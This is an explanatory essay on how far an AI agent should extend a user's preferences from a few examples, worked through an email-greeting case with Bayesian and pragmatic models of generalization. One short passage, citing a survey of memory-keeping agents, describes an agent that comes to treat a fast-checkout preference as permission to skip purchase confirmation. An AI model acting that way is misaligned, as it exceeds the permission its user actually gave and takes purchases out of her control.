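# How far an AI agent should extrapolate a user's preferences from a few examples

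## What does an agent have to infer from a few examples?

AI agents now write email, book travel and edit documents for a user. The user states some of her preferences outright, but the agent has to infer much of the rest from examples, meaning choices it has seen her make, and from her corrections. Extrapolation means acting on a preference in a situation where the user has neither shown nor stated it. An agent that learns from examples has to extrapolate because a new task is never exactly the same as one it has seen. It therefore has to decide how broadly to apply each preference.

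In a hypothetical case, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox has seen her write three messages, all to members of her team. None of them opens with a greeting such as "Hi Tom". She now tells the assistant to write to a client about a late delivery. The assistant normally begins its drafts with a greeting, so it has to decide whether this one should have one.

She evidently likes to leave out greetings in some situations, and the agent has to infer which ones. The set of situations in which a preference applies is its scope. Suppose this preference has only three possible scopes: her team of 10 people, her whole company of 40 (including the team), or all 200 of her contacts (including clients).

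| If the preference covers | Message to a teammate | Message to a colleague outside the team | Message to a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| her team (10 people) | no greeting | greeting | greeting |
| her company (40 people) | no greeting | no greeting | greeting |
| all her contacts (200 people) | no greeting | no greeting | no greeting |

The three messages the assistant has seen all belong in the column for teammates, where the three rows are the same. A user with any of these preferences would have written the messages exactly as she did, so by themselves they don't rule out any of the preferences or show how the assistant should write to the client.

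Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, call this situation task ambiguity, meaning that more than one task is consistent with the learner's instructions or examples. One of their test sentences, "The duck is in the canyon", mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so a learner who sees it labeled X cannot know which of the two determined the label. They distinguish this from ambiguity in the input, as when a nurse hands a doctor "her phone" and the reader has to work out whose phone it is. The request for an email to the client is clear, but the assistant doesn't know the user's rule about greetings.

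A real mailbox would also allow far more than three candidate scopes. All three messages may have been short replies, or she may have typed them on her phone before nine in the morning, so the habit may apply only to short replies, to her phone or to mornings. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian named Max runs past. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, Max alone, or even all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse, since nothing in the scene rules that out. Dalmatians, dogs and animals nest inside one another, as the team, the company and the contacts do, so one sighting of Max fits all three categories.

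How widely a habit applies also depends on the reason behind it, which may extend to more than greetings. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a study of how well language models follow a user's preferences over long conversations, uses the term "generalized preferences" for ones that differ from the original but follow from similar underlying reasons. The three messages fit two different reasons for skipping greetings. The user may skip them because she talks to her team all day anyway, which would limit the habit to the team. If she finds pleasantries a waste of time, she would also want to skip the greeting to the client, and probably "Kind regards" too.

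### Too far, or not far enough

Suppose the preference covers only her team, and the assistant sends the client a message that begins "The delivery will be late." The assistant has over-extrapolated by treating the preference's scope as wider than it is. The client gets a curt message under her name, and she may never find out, because people who feel slighted seldom complain about a missing greeting.

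Under-extrapolation is the opposite error, in which the assistant treats the scope of a preference as narrower than it is. If she never uses greetings but the assistant keeps adding them for everyone outside the team, she has to delete "Dear Ms Okafor" from one draft after another. Or the assistant asks her whether to leave out the greeting for the accounts department, then for suppliers, then for clients. Each deletion or answer takes her only a few seconds, but it is annoying to repeat a preference she has already shown the assistant.

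In email, extrapolating too far will often be the worse mistake, but in other tasks extrapolating too little can be worse. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy has twice sent back a restaurant dish because it contained peanuts. If an assistant treats this as a complaint about those two restaurants and orders her groceries without checking for peanuts, it has extrapolated too little, and she could end up in hospital.

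Developers met the first of these errors early on, when models applied feedback where it did not belong. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) starts from an instruction much like the greeting case: "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that then drops emojis from messages to friends has applied the feedback too broadly. The paper sorts new requests by their relation to the feedback. If a user wants only code, with no explanation, in answer to Python coding questions, a request for a queue class in Python is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. Near-scope requests are harder. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for work on language resembles the requests the feedback covers, but the model should answer it as before. In these cases the user has stated the boundary ("to my boss", "Python coding questions").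 A user who merely writes three emails has not stated one, so the assistant cannot tell whether the client is in scope or only near it.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use what they remember about a user, has its graders consider both whether an answer lets a preference govern too much and whether it discards one that is still useful. Its rules let an answer freely mention or accommodate a preference, but count it as misuse when the preference controls a part of the decision outside the preference's valid scope.

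The stakes are higher once the agent can act as well as talk. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, separates facts about a user, which an agent considers as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. A standing instruction can also broaden without anyone deciding it should. In an example the survey takes from Xu and colleagues (a different Xu), a preference for fast checkout builds up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip the confirmation step on a purchase. The user wanted less clicking but had not agreed to let the agent buy things without her confirmation.

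An assistant can make the same two errors when interpreting plain requests. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call for interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. The assistant at least has words to interpret in a request, but the user has said nothing about the limits of the greeting habit.

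### Extend, ask, or keep the default

When writing to a client, the assistant has three options. It can extend the preference and leave out the greeting. It can ask the user whether clients should get one. Or it can keep its default behaviour, as if it had never seen the three messages, and begin with "Dear Ms Okafor".

Keeping the default may be the cautious choice for a message to a client, but it assumes that one of the narrower scopes is right, and it is wrong if the user greets nobody. Asking also takes effort from the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) weighs the effort of reading a question and writing an answer, along with the harm of receiving the wrong action. It also accounts for users correcting the agent after it acts, without being asked, which happens all the time in practice. Whether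 to ask therefore depends on how much better the agent can expect its decision to be with the answer, which decision theorists call the value of information.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, frames the choice in much the same way. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill the gap from context or files, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. This is good advice for the greeting, since the user's sent folder may hold years of messages to clients. The assistant still faces the choice only if the folder holds no such messages, or some of each kind.

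OpenAI also warns that trivial questions waste the user's time, and says the assistant may do better to state an assumption she can correct. Asked about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to look at a different Rochester if the user meant one. The assistant in the email case could likewise leave out the greeting and tell her so in a line above the draft. That works as long as she reads drafts before they go out. Some wrong assumptions can't be corrected afterward, and OpenAI's example is a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. This guidance dates from October 2025. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how assistants should deal with teenagers and with false premises.

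### From behaviour to preferences

It helps to distinguish what the evidence implies from what it only makes likely. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) calls a question determined if the known preferences settle it. For example, someone who prefers apples to bread and bread to cheese prefers apples to cheese. If we know only that she prefers apples to both bread and cheese, her choice between bread and cheese is undetermined, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell from this. Whether the client should get a greeting is undetermined in the same sense. The user may never even have thought about it and may have no settled wish for the assistant to discover.

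The agent still has to decide whether to open the email with a greeting, so it needs to estimate how likely each scope is. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives the possible scopes before it sees the evidence. The prior can draw on general knowledge, for instance that many people write more formally to clients than to the colleague at the next desk. The posterior is the same set of probabilities updated on the evidence. If the assistant had also seen her write "Dear Mr Lindqvist" to a client, the widest of the three scopes would have become much less likely. Her actual messages are consistent with all three scopes, but they can still shift the probabilities, because examples that all fall inside a small scope may favour it over a larger one that fits them equally well (the size principle). Two assistants with different priors could read the same mailbox, reason correctly, and make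 different choices about greeting the client.

The evidence can include demonstrations and corrections. In a demonstration, the user does the task herself and the agent observes, as with the three messages. In a correction, she changes or objects to something the agent did. If the assistant drafts a note to Tom and she strikes out "Hi Tom", she has told it rather directly that this draft was wrong, but it still can't tell whether the lesson applies to Tom, the team or everyone.

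*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The "agent" here is whoever is being observed, in this case the user. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a reward function scores what happens, with higher scores for what the agent wants more. The problem is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

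If the assistant only copies how the user writes to teammates, it has nothing to go on when writing to clients. If it infers what she is after, such as speed, or informality among people who know each other, it can work out how to write to people she has never written to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that the reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than the behaviour itself. But inferring the reward function is an ill-posed problem, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour. A user who values speed above all and a user who is informal only with friends could both have written the three messages.

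### Who has studied the problem

Several fields arrived at this problem separately. Psychologists who study concept learning ask how people get from a few instances to a whole category, as in the case of the child with the Dalmatian. Such a learner often has only positive examples, because she hears what people call a dog but is seldom told what isn't one. The assistant is in the same position, since it has three messages without a greeting and none with one.

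Pragmatics is the study, in linguistics and philosophy, of how listeners infer what a speaker means but leaves unstated. Xu and Tenenbaum say that a theory of word learning has to explain this kind of inference, in which a learner's conclusions depend on how she thinks the examples came about and on what the speaker was trying to convey. If the user had picked out three messages and forwarded them to the assistant as models, she would have been trying to tell it something, which she was not doing with messages it merely came across in her mailbox.

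Economists infer preferences from what people choose, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares one family of their methods with its counterpart in computer science. Economists and AI researchers are also both interested in preference elicitation, where the investigator asks people questions or offers them choices to learn what they want, instead of waiting for them to reveal it.

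Roboticists face the same problem when a person teaches a robot by guiding its arm through a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a robot cannot tell from such demonstrations alone whether a person who seems indifferent to some feature really is. In the email case, that feature is the recipient's relation to the user. All three recipients were teammates, so the messages cannot show whether that relation matters to her. In the paper's method, the robot names the uncertain feature in ordinary language so that the person can attend to it in her next demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles the assistant's situation. Participants first saw three robot movements that left unclear how much one feature mattered (a laptop in one task, a human in the other). They then answered ten questions about which behaviour they preferred.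 In some conditions, they first received an explanation of which feature was in doubt.

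## How general a rule do a few examples support?

The user's three messages to teammates fit all three scopes, so the assistant can't rule any of them out. But it can compare how likely the messages would be under each scope. If the user greets nobody, her messages without a greeting could have gone to any of 200 people, so it would be surprising for all three to go to her ten teammates. That would be expected if she skips greetings only with her team.

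The mathematics behind this intuition comes from psychology, and it began with generalization from a single example. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that people and other animals extend what they have learned about one thing to a second thing less readily the more the two differ. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, restate this law as an exponential decline, where *d* is the distance between *x* and *y* in the learner's own sense of what resembles what:

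$$s_{xy} = e^{-d(x,y)}$$

Shepard traced the decline to the learner's uncertainty about where a category ends. Suppose a doctor finds that a patient with a hormone level of 60 is healthy. Most of the possible healthy ranges that include 60 also include 61, but fewer include 80, so the doctor should be less confident that 80 is healthy than that 61 is.

Shepard's law covers generalizing from one example to one new case. Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues later extended his reasoning to several examples, and that extension applies directly to the email case.

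### The email case, step by step

The assistant starts with its candidate scopes (10, 40 and 200 people) and a prior for each. Let the priors be equal, at one third. Next it needs the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if a given scope were the true one. Assume for now that the recipients of her messages without greetings are a random draw from the true scope, though other assumptions about where examples come from give different answers. A scope *h* with |*h*| people in it then gives each of them a probability of 1/|*h*|, and for a set *X* of *n* examples that all fall inside the scope

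$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

If any example falls outside the scope, the likelihood is zero.

Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by its prior and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With equal priors, only the likelihoods matter. After one message to a teammate they are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.005, which add up to 0.13, so the posterior for the team is 0.1/0.13, or 0.769. After three messages the likelihoods are one in a thousand, one in 64,000 and one in 8 million, and the team's posterior is 0.984.

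The assistant can calculate the chance that the preference covers a particular person without settling on one scope. It adds up the posteriors of all the scopes that include that person. A colleague outside the team belongs to two of them, the company and the full contact list, while a client belongs only to the contact list.

| Messages seen, all to teammates | Posterior: team | Posterior: company | Posterior: all contacts | Chance it covers a colleague outside the team | Chance it covers a client |
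|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| one | 0.769 | 0.192 | 0.038 | 0.231 | 0.038 |
| two | 0.939 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.002 |
| three | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

The chance that the habit extends to a colleague outside the team falls from 0.231 after the first message to 0.016 after the third, although nothing in the later messages contradicts the wider scopes. The size principle explains the drop. The company is four times as large as the team, so each further message to a teammate divides the odds of the company-wide scope relative to the team scope by four. For the full list of contacts, the factor is twenty.

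More examples therefore do not always justify a broader rule. Three messages to teammates support a narrower rule than one message does. Broad rules need varied examples. If two of the messages go to teammates and the third to a colleague in another department, the rule cannot be limited to the team, and a company-wide rule has a posterior probability of 0.992. If one goes to a teammate, one to a colleague outside the team and one to a client, three examples are enough to establish the widest rule, which covers 200 people, because no narrower scope includes all three recipients.

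That last conclusion is fragile, because the message to the client could be a slip. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models how people guess the rule behind a set of numbers, and it allows for slips by assuming that a small share of the examples are drawn at random, regardless of the rule. Suppose 5% of the user's messages without greetings are slips, equally likely to go to any contact. After one message to each sort of recipient, the company scope has a posterior of 0.52 and the widest scope 0.45. The message to the client is 20 times less probable under the company scope than under the widest scope, but the other two messages together are 23 times more probable. A second message to a client without a greeting would raise the widest scope's posterior to 0.94. An assistant that allows for slips should therefore wait for a second exception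 before it widens a rule that much.

### Whether people generalize this way

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle on people learning made-up words. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke a different language and needed help picking out objects. The students saw either one object or three with the same name ("Here is a fep"), then chose the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three objects were either all Dalmatians, three kinds of dog, or three kinds of animal, with similar sets for peppers and trucks.

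Children aged three and four did the same task with toys. In the first version, they chose freely among the 24 objects, and many picked only a few. In the second version, with 36 new children, the experimenter held up ten objects one at a time and asked about each. The table shows the results for the adults and the second group of children, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples shown | Adults: other dogs chosen | Adults: other animals chosen | Children: other dogs accepted | Children: other animals accepted |
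|---|---|---|---|---|
| one dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The adults' choices of other dogs fell from 76% after one Dalmatian to 16% after three. A learner who only eliminates possibilities would not have changed her mind, because the second and third Dalmatians ruled out no meaning that the first had left open. Xu and Tenenbaum attribute the change to a "suspicious coincidence", since three Dalmatians in a row would be surprising if "fep" meant any dog. Varied sets had the opposite effect, as in the email case, and adults who saw three different animals extended the word to nearly all the animals.

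In the second version with children, the experimenter named the single object three times, so that the children heard the word equally often in both conditions. They still extended the word more widely after one object than after three, so they were evidently responding to the number of objects and not to how often they heard the word. Similarly, for the assistant, three messages to Tom are not the same evidence as messages to three different teammates, because the messages to Tom would also fit a fourth scope that includes only him.

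Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, offered a different explanation. People who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them and notice and remember the spots, which alone could make them choose narrowly. With the objects on screen together, 19 adults behaved much as Xu and Tenenbaum's had, choosing 48% of the other dogs (or other peppers, or other trucks) after one example and 11% after three. Another 20 adults saw the three objects one at a time, for a second each, and the effect reversed, with 31% chosen after one example and 53% after three. When the number of examples was raised to six, choices also broadened, from 40% after one example to 52% after six, although the Bayesian account predicts that they should have narrowed further.

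In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) then ran 12 experiments with 50 people each and reproduced both results. They traced the difference to the order of the trials. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the single objects first, while Spencer and colleagues had begun their one-at-a-time experiments with the sets of three. When the single objects came first, people narrowed their choices after three examples even if the examples appeared one at a time, and the effect was large (between 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations). When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three Dalmatians treats a single Dalmatian shown later as a fourth example.

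Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why giving the later Dalmatian a new name, which should have signalled a fresh start, made no difference. Lewis and Frank also call their account of the reversal highly speculative. The effect seems to weaken when people see the examples in separate situations. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell, in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, found little narrowing among adults who encountered a word this way, even after five Dalmatians. In *Spotting Dalmatians*, children also kept to the broad meaning unless they were learning words that contrasted at the narrower level or heard a hint such as "It's a kind of dog."

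A user's examples usually arrive this way, days or weeks apart. But the dispute is about human attention and memory, and an assistant that can search a whole mailbox can view every message the user ever sent together. If the recipients are a random sample from the scope, the size principle is the right calculation for the assistant, whether or not people follow it.

Evidence for the size principle also comes from outside word learning. Peterson and Griffiths studied how similar people find pairs of things, such as two birds or two tools. Two things seem alike partly because they share features, and if the size principle holds, a shared feature that few things have should add more to a pair's similarity than one that nearly all things have. They estimated each feature's weight from people's ratings and compared it with the number of things that have the feature. Rarer features did count for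 more, with an average correlation of −0.43 across 15 categories of words, −0.63 across 17 other sets of ratings, and about −0.42 across five sets of photographs.

The −0.63 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the 17 sets had only a handful of usable features. The perfect −1.00 for fish rests on just two, and two points always lie on a straight line. Peterson and Griffiths also note earlier work by Navarro and Perfors showing that the same pattern can arise without random sampling if learners look for features whose members are much alike. The ratings therefore support giving small categories more weight, but they don't show that people assume examples come from the true category.

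People could generalize this way without calculating probabilities. Gliozzi and Plunkett (2018), in *Self-organizing maps and generalization*, trained a very small neural network, a grid of nine units, on points along a line. Compared with training on 50 and 60 alone, the network generalized less beyond the training range when trained on six points between 50 and 60, and more when trained on 30 and 60. It has no prior or likelihood, but it represents tightly packed examples more accurately, so a new point at a given distance matches them less well. An assistant built on a neural network might show the right pattern for similar reasons, and we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was weighing how broadly a preference applies.

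### Where the prior comes from

Equal priors were harmless with three sensible scopes, but they would not work for a learner that considered every possible scope. A list of 200 contacts has 2^200 subsets, one of which contains only the three people who received the messages. With equal priors, the size principle always makes this subset the most probable, as Xu and Tenenbaum point out, and an assistant that chose it would not generalize at all. Averaging over all the subsets doesn't help, because it gives every other contact the same probability, close to one half, whether that contact is a teammate or a client. The assistant can learn something about people outside the sample only if it starts by treating some scopes as far more plausible than others.

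The choice of candidates determines much of that belief. Xu and Tenenbaum built theirs from people's similarity ratings, grouping the most similar objects first and merging those groups into larger ones. They also expect people to favour distinctive groups, which are more likely to have names. "Her team" is a more distinctive group than "everyone whose surname begins with a letter before M", even if both fit the three messages. Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, likewise weigh priors against likelihoods in large sets of candidates, to prevent both under- and over-generalization. Without the priors, the size principle would favour small, contrived scopes that happen to fit.

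Learners can pick up a prior from experience. After one example, adults extended a new word to 76% of the other dogs, while children extended it to only 40%. Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that adults have learned over the years that everyday names are mostly for things like dogs and cars, and seldom for Dalmatians or vehicles. That would be knowledge of how broad word meanings tend to be, rather than of what any one word means.

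An assistant that serves many people could learn in the same way how widely preferences of a given kind usually extend. A peanut allergy applies at every restaurant, whereas a taste for red wine may depend on the dish. Someone who has known a few people with allergies doesn't need to see a new acquaintance refuse peanuts in ten places. Ellis gives the general formula for learning a prior from many earlier sets of data:

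$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; p(\theta) \prod_{D} \sum_{C} p(D \mid C)\, p_\theta(C)$$

In the email case, each *D* would be one user's messages, each *C* a possible scope, and *θ* the share of users who have each scope. The assistant looks for the shares that make all the users' messages together most probable, while also accounting for how plausible those shares were to begin with, *p*(*θ*). It doesn't need to know any user's true scope, because the formula sums over the possible scopes. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because the assistant learns about users in general and about each user at the same time.

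Suppose the assistant has learned that, of the people who skip greetings, 10% do so only with their team, 20% throughout the company and 70% with everyone. After one message to a teammate, the chance that a new user's habit covers clients is 0.189, compared with 0.038 under equal priors. That difference could well change what the assistant does. After three messages the chance is 0.0008, and the prior hardly matters. For the habit to be as likely as not to cover clients after three messages, the assistant would have had to start with odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favour of "everyone" over "only their team".

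This is a lot of certainty to get from three emails. It depends on treating the recipients as a random sample from the scope, which is doubtful if the user spends most of her day writing to her team anyway. A learned prior favours what most people do, so it will misjudge an unusual user.

Someone still has to supply the candidate scopes, and nobody has listed them for a real mailbox. Ellis had a language model propose candidates in plain English and tested this on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that follow a hidden rule and judges which other numbers follow it too. Given only 16, the rule might be even numbers, square numbers, powers of two or numbers near 16. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are nearly certain that it is powers of two. There are 50 even numbers in the range but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so by the size principle the four examples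 favour powers of two over even numbers by a factor of about 4,800.

In Ellis's method, the language model suggests up to 100 rules, and the program weights each one by its prior and by how well it predicts the examples. The results closely matched human judgments not used in the tuning when the prior was tuned to people's ratings. The match was much worse when the rules were written in computer code instead of English. For the email case, a language model could suggest "people she talks to every day" or "quick replies", scopes that a programmer probably wouldn't think to list.

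### Language models as learners

Ellis also gave the number game directly to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and its answers differed markedly from people's. Ellis notes that they aren't necessarily wrong, because nothing settles whether 30 belongs with 60. Other tests do have correct answers, such as AmbiBench, which Tamkin and colleagues built in 2022. In each of its six tasks, sentences like the one about the duck in the canyon are labeled according to one of two features. People and models guessed each sentence's label and saw the correct one before moving to the next, for up to 20 sentences.

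The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the human participants. It was large for 2022 and trained on human feedback, and neither was enough alone. Feedback training made a smaller model worse. Every model fell well short of an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples make the task clear and then makes no mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues also found that language models without feedback training could learn the skill. After training on a small number of deliberately ambiguous examples, they did better than the feedback-trained models on ambiguous tasks that were new to them.

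AmbiBench is easier than the email case in one respect. Its learners see sentences with both labels, so they can rule out the wrong feature when an example eventually contradicts it. The assistant has only messages without greetings. The number game is closer to the assistant's situation because players see only numbers that fit the rule.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They used 255 sets of examples that people had already judged, and asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 ten times. They measured how far people's and o1-mini's answers were from those of a Bayesian model like the one above, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1. People scored 0.36 and o1-mini scored 0.56. The gap between people and o1-mini was widest after a single example. Shown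 one number, people extended the rule to nearby numbers and to some that shared a property with it, such as being a multiple of five, while o1-mini accepted little beyond the number itself. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

Bazigaran and Sohn looked for the cause by removing parts of the Bayesian model. The version that best matched o1-mini had no prior and chose whatever rule made the examples most probable. When the only example is one number, that rule is the number alone, just as the best subset of contacts was the three people who had received messages. An assistant that reasoned this way would see one message to Tom without a greeting and leave out the greeting only for Tom. The study's other models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, generalized even less systematically. All four are well behind the models of late 2026, so current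 assistants may not reason this way.

The same comparison is also weak evidence against the size principle as an account of human judgment. When Bazigaran and Sohn replaced it with a plain check of whether each rule fits the examples, the model matched human answers slightly better (0.33 versus 0.36, where lower is better). When they removed the prior, the match was far worse, at 0.66. In this game, at least, people's judgments depended much more on which rules they found plausible beforehand than on how many numbers each rule covered.

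## Does it matter why the user gave those examples?

If the three recipients were drawn at random from the people the user's preference covers, the probability that she skips greetings only with her team is 0.984. But she may have written to three teammates only because she was working with them that day, or she may have chosen the messages to show the assistant how she likes to write. The assistant's sampling assumption is its belief about where its examples came from, and the same three messages support different conclusions under different assumptions.

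### Examples that merely came up

Suppose a deadline kept the user busy with her team all morning. The recipients of her messages depended on her work, and her preference determined only whether each message had a greeting. If *q* is the probability that her next message goes to any particular teammate, the probability of these three recipients is *q*³, whether she skips greetings with her team, with the company or with everyone. Because *q*³ is the same for all three scopes, it cancels out of Bayes' rule.

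The posterior therefore stays at one third for each scope. The chance that the habit covers a colleague outside the team is 0.667, compared with 0.016 in the previous section, and the chance that it covers a client is 0.333, compared with 0.0001. A hundred more messages to teammates would not change these probabilities. The assistant learns about the scope only from messages to people whom some candidate scopes include and others exclude. If she wrote "Dear Mr Lindqvist" to a client, that would rule out the widest scope and lower the chance for the colleague to 0.5.

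*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) illustrates the difference with a speaker who is thinking of the word "cat". In weak sampling, the speaker picks any object in the room, perhaps a desk, and says whether it is a cat. In strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from the cats. The size principle applies only to strong sampling, because only then does the number of cats affect how likely the speaker is to pick a particular one.

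For an assistant, the answer depends partly on how it collected the messages. If it read the last three messages in the user's sent folder and found that none had a greeting, the recipients were whoever she happened to write to, so the lack of clients among them isn't evidence that she greets clients. But if it searched the folder for messages without greetings and opened three at random, the lack of clients is some evidence that she does greet them, because the search could only return messages where she hadn't used a greeting.

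It may not count for much, though, because the search samples messages, not people. Suppose 90% of her mail goes to teammates, 8% to other colleagues and 2% to clients. Even if she greets nobody, there is a 0.73 probability that three random results would all be to teammates. The probability that the habit covers a colleague outside the team therefore falls only slightly, from the assistant's initial 0.667 to 0.60. The figure of 0.016 is correct only if she writes equally often to everyone in the scope, which hardly anyone does.

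### Examples chosen to teach

Now suppose the user forwards the three messages with the note "This is how I like to write." She chose them so that the assistant would draw the right conclusion, and the assistant can take that into account. If she had wanted it to skip greetings with everyone, a message to a client would have shown that better than three messages to teammates.

Shafto and colleagues turn this reasoning into a pair of equations. The teacher knows the correct hypothesis *h* (here, the scope) and tends to choose examples *d* that make the learner believe it:

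$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The number *α* measures how hard the teacher tries. At zero, she picks at random among examples that fit the hypothesis, and as it grows she comes ever closer to always picking the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. Each equation contains the other, so substituting the second into the first gives a recursive formula:

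$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \left(\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}\right)^{\alpha}$$

One way to solve it is to start with a teacher who chooses examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude from them, adjust the teacher's choices to that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In a simplified email case, the user can forward one of three sets of messages: one with only teammates, one that includes other colleagues but no client, or one that includes a client. If she skips greetings only with her team, she can send only the first set. If she skips them with everyone at the company, she can send either of the first two, and if she greets nobody, she can send any of the three.

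If a user picks at random among the sets she has, the probability that she sends the teammates set is 1, 1/2 or 1/3 as the scope widens. With equal priors, an assistant that receives this set gives the team scope a probability of 0.545 and the widest scope 0.182. A user who greets nobody can foresee that the teammates set would lead the assistant to give the right answer a probability of only 0.182, while a set with a client would make it certain. At *α* = 1 she therefore sends the set with a client 63% of the time. An assistant that expects users to choose this way raises the probability of the team scope to 0.701 when it sees only teammates. Another round of this reasoning raises it to 0.775, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

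| How the examples came about | Three teammates: chance the habit covers another colleague | Three teammates: chance it covers a client | Two teammates and one other colleague: chance it covers a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| they merely came up | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| drawn at random from the scope | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| chosen to teach (after many rounds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a user chooses examples to teach an agent, what they leave out is also evidence. Ho, Littman and colleagues explain why in *Showing versus Doing*, using the concept of even numbers. Drawing even numbers at random, with replacement, is as likely to produce 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202. A teacher would choose the second set, because a learner who saw only twos would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A helpful teacher with a broad rule in mind shows varied cases, so a learner who sees only similar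 cases can infer that the rule is narrow.

### The same reasoning about words

Listeners reason similarly about what a speaker could have said. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, and someone asks for "the blue one". Both blue objects fit. But if she wanted the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so she probably wants the square.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, made this precise in what became known as the Rational Speech Acts model. Let |*w*| be the number of objects in the context *C* that a word *w* fits. The speaker chooses among the words that are true of the intended object *r* with probability

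$$P(w \mid r, C) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w'} 1/|w'|}$$

A speaker who means the circle says "blue" with a probability of one third, because "blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" with a probability of one half, because "blue" and "square" both fit two objects. If the listener had no reason to expect one object over another, then after hearing "blue" they assign a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the circle.

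Frank and Goodman derived the speaker's rule by assuming that she wants to leave a literal-minded listener with as little uncertainty as possible, and they point out that the result is again the size principle. The listener then reasons about that speaker and stops, whereas Shafto's teacher and learner keep adjusting to each other. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with participants' average bets on which word a speaker would use. When other participants bet on which object the speaker meant, the correlation was 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases in which the model was certain.

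The derivation also has a term for the effort of saying each word, which Frank and Goodman held constant because their words were about equally hard to say. But some emails are easier to forward than others. A user in a hurry may forward the three messages at the top of her sent folder, and if those happen to be to teammates, the assistant can infer little from the lack of an email to a client.

The assistant also can't learn anything from the lack of a client message among the examples if the user had none to forward, so it needs some idea of what else she could have shown. In most models of this kind, researchers write out the alternatives by hand. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models propose them instead, and the proposals worked well. The language models were less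 reliable when they had to judge the alternatives by formal criteria than when an intuitive judgment was enough. For the email case, this suggests having a language model list the messages she might have forwarded and using ordinary code to calculate the probabilities.

### Whether people teach and learn this way

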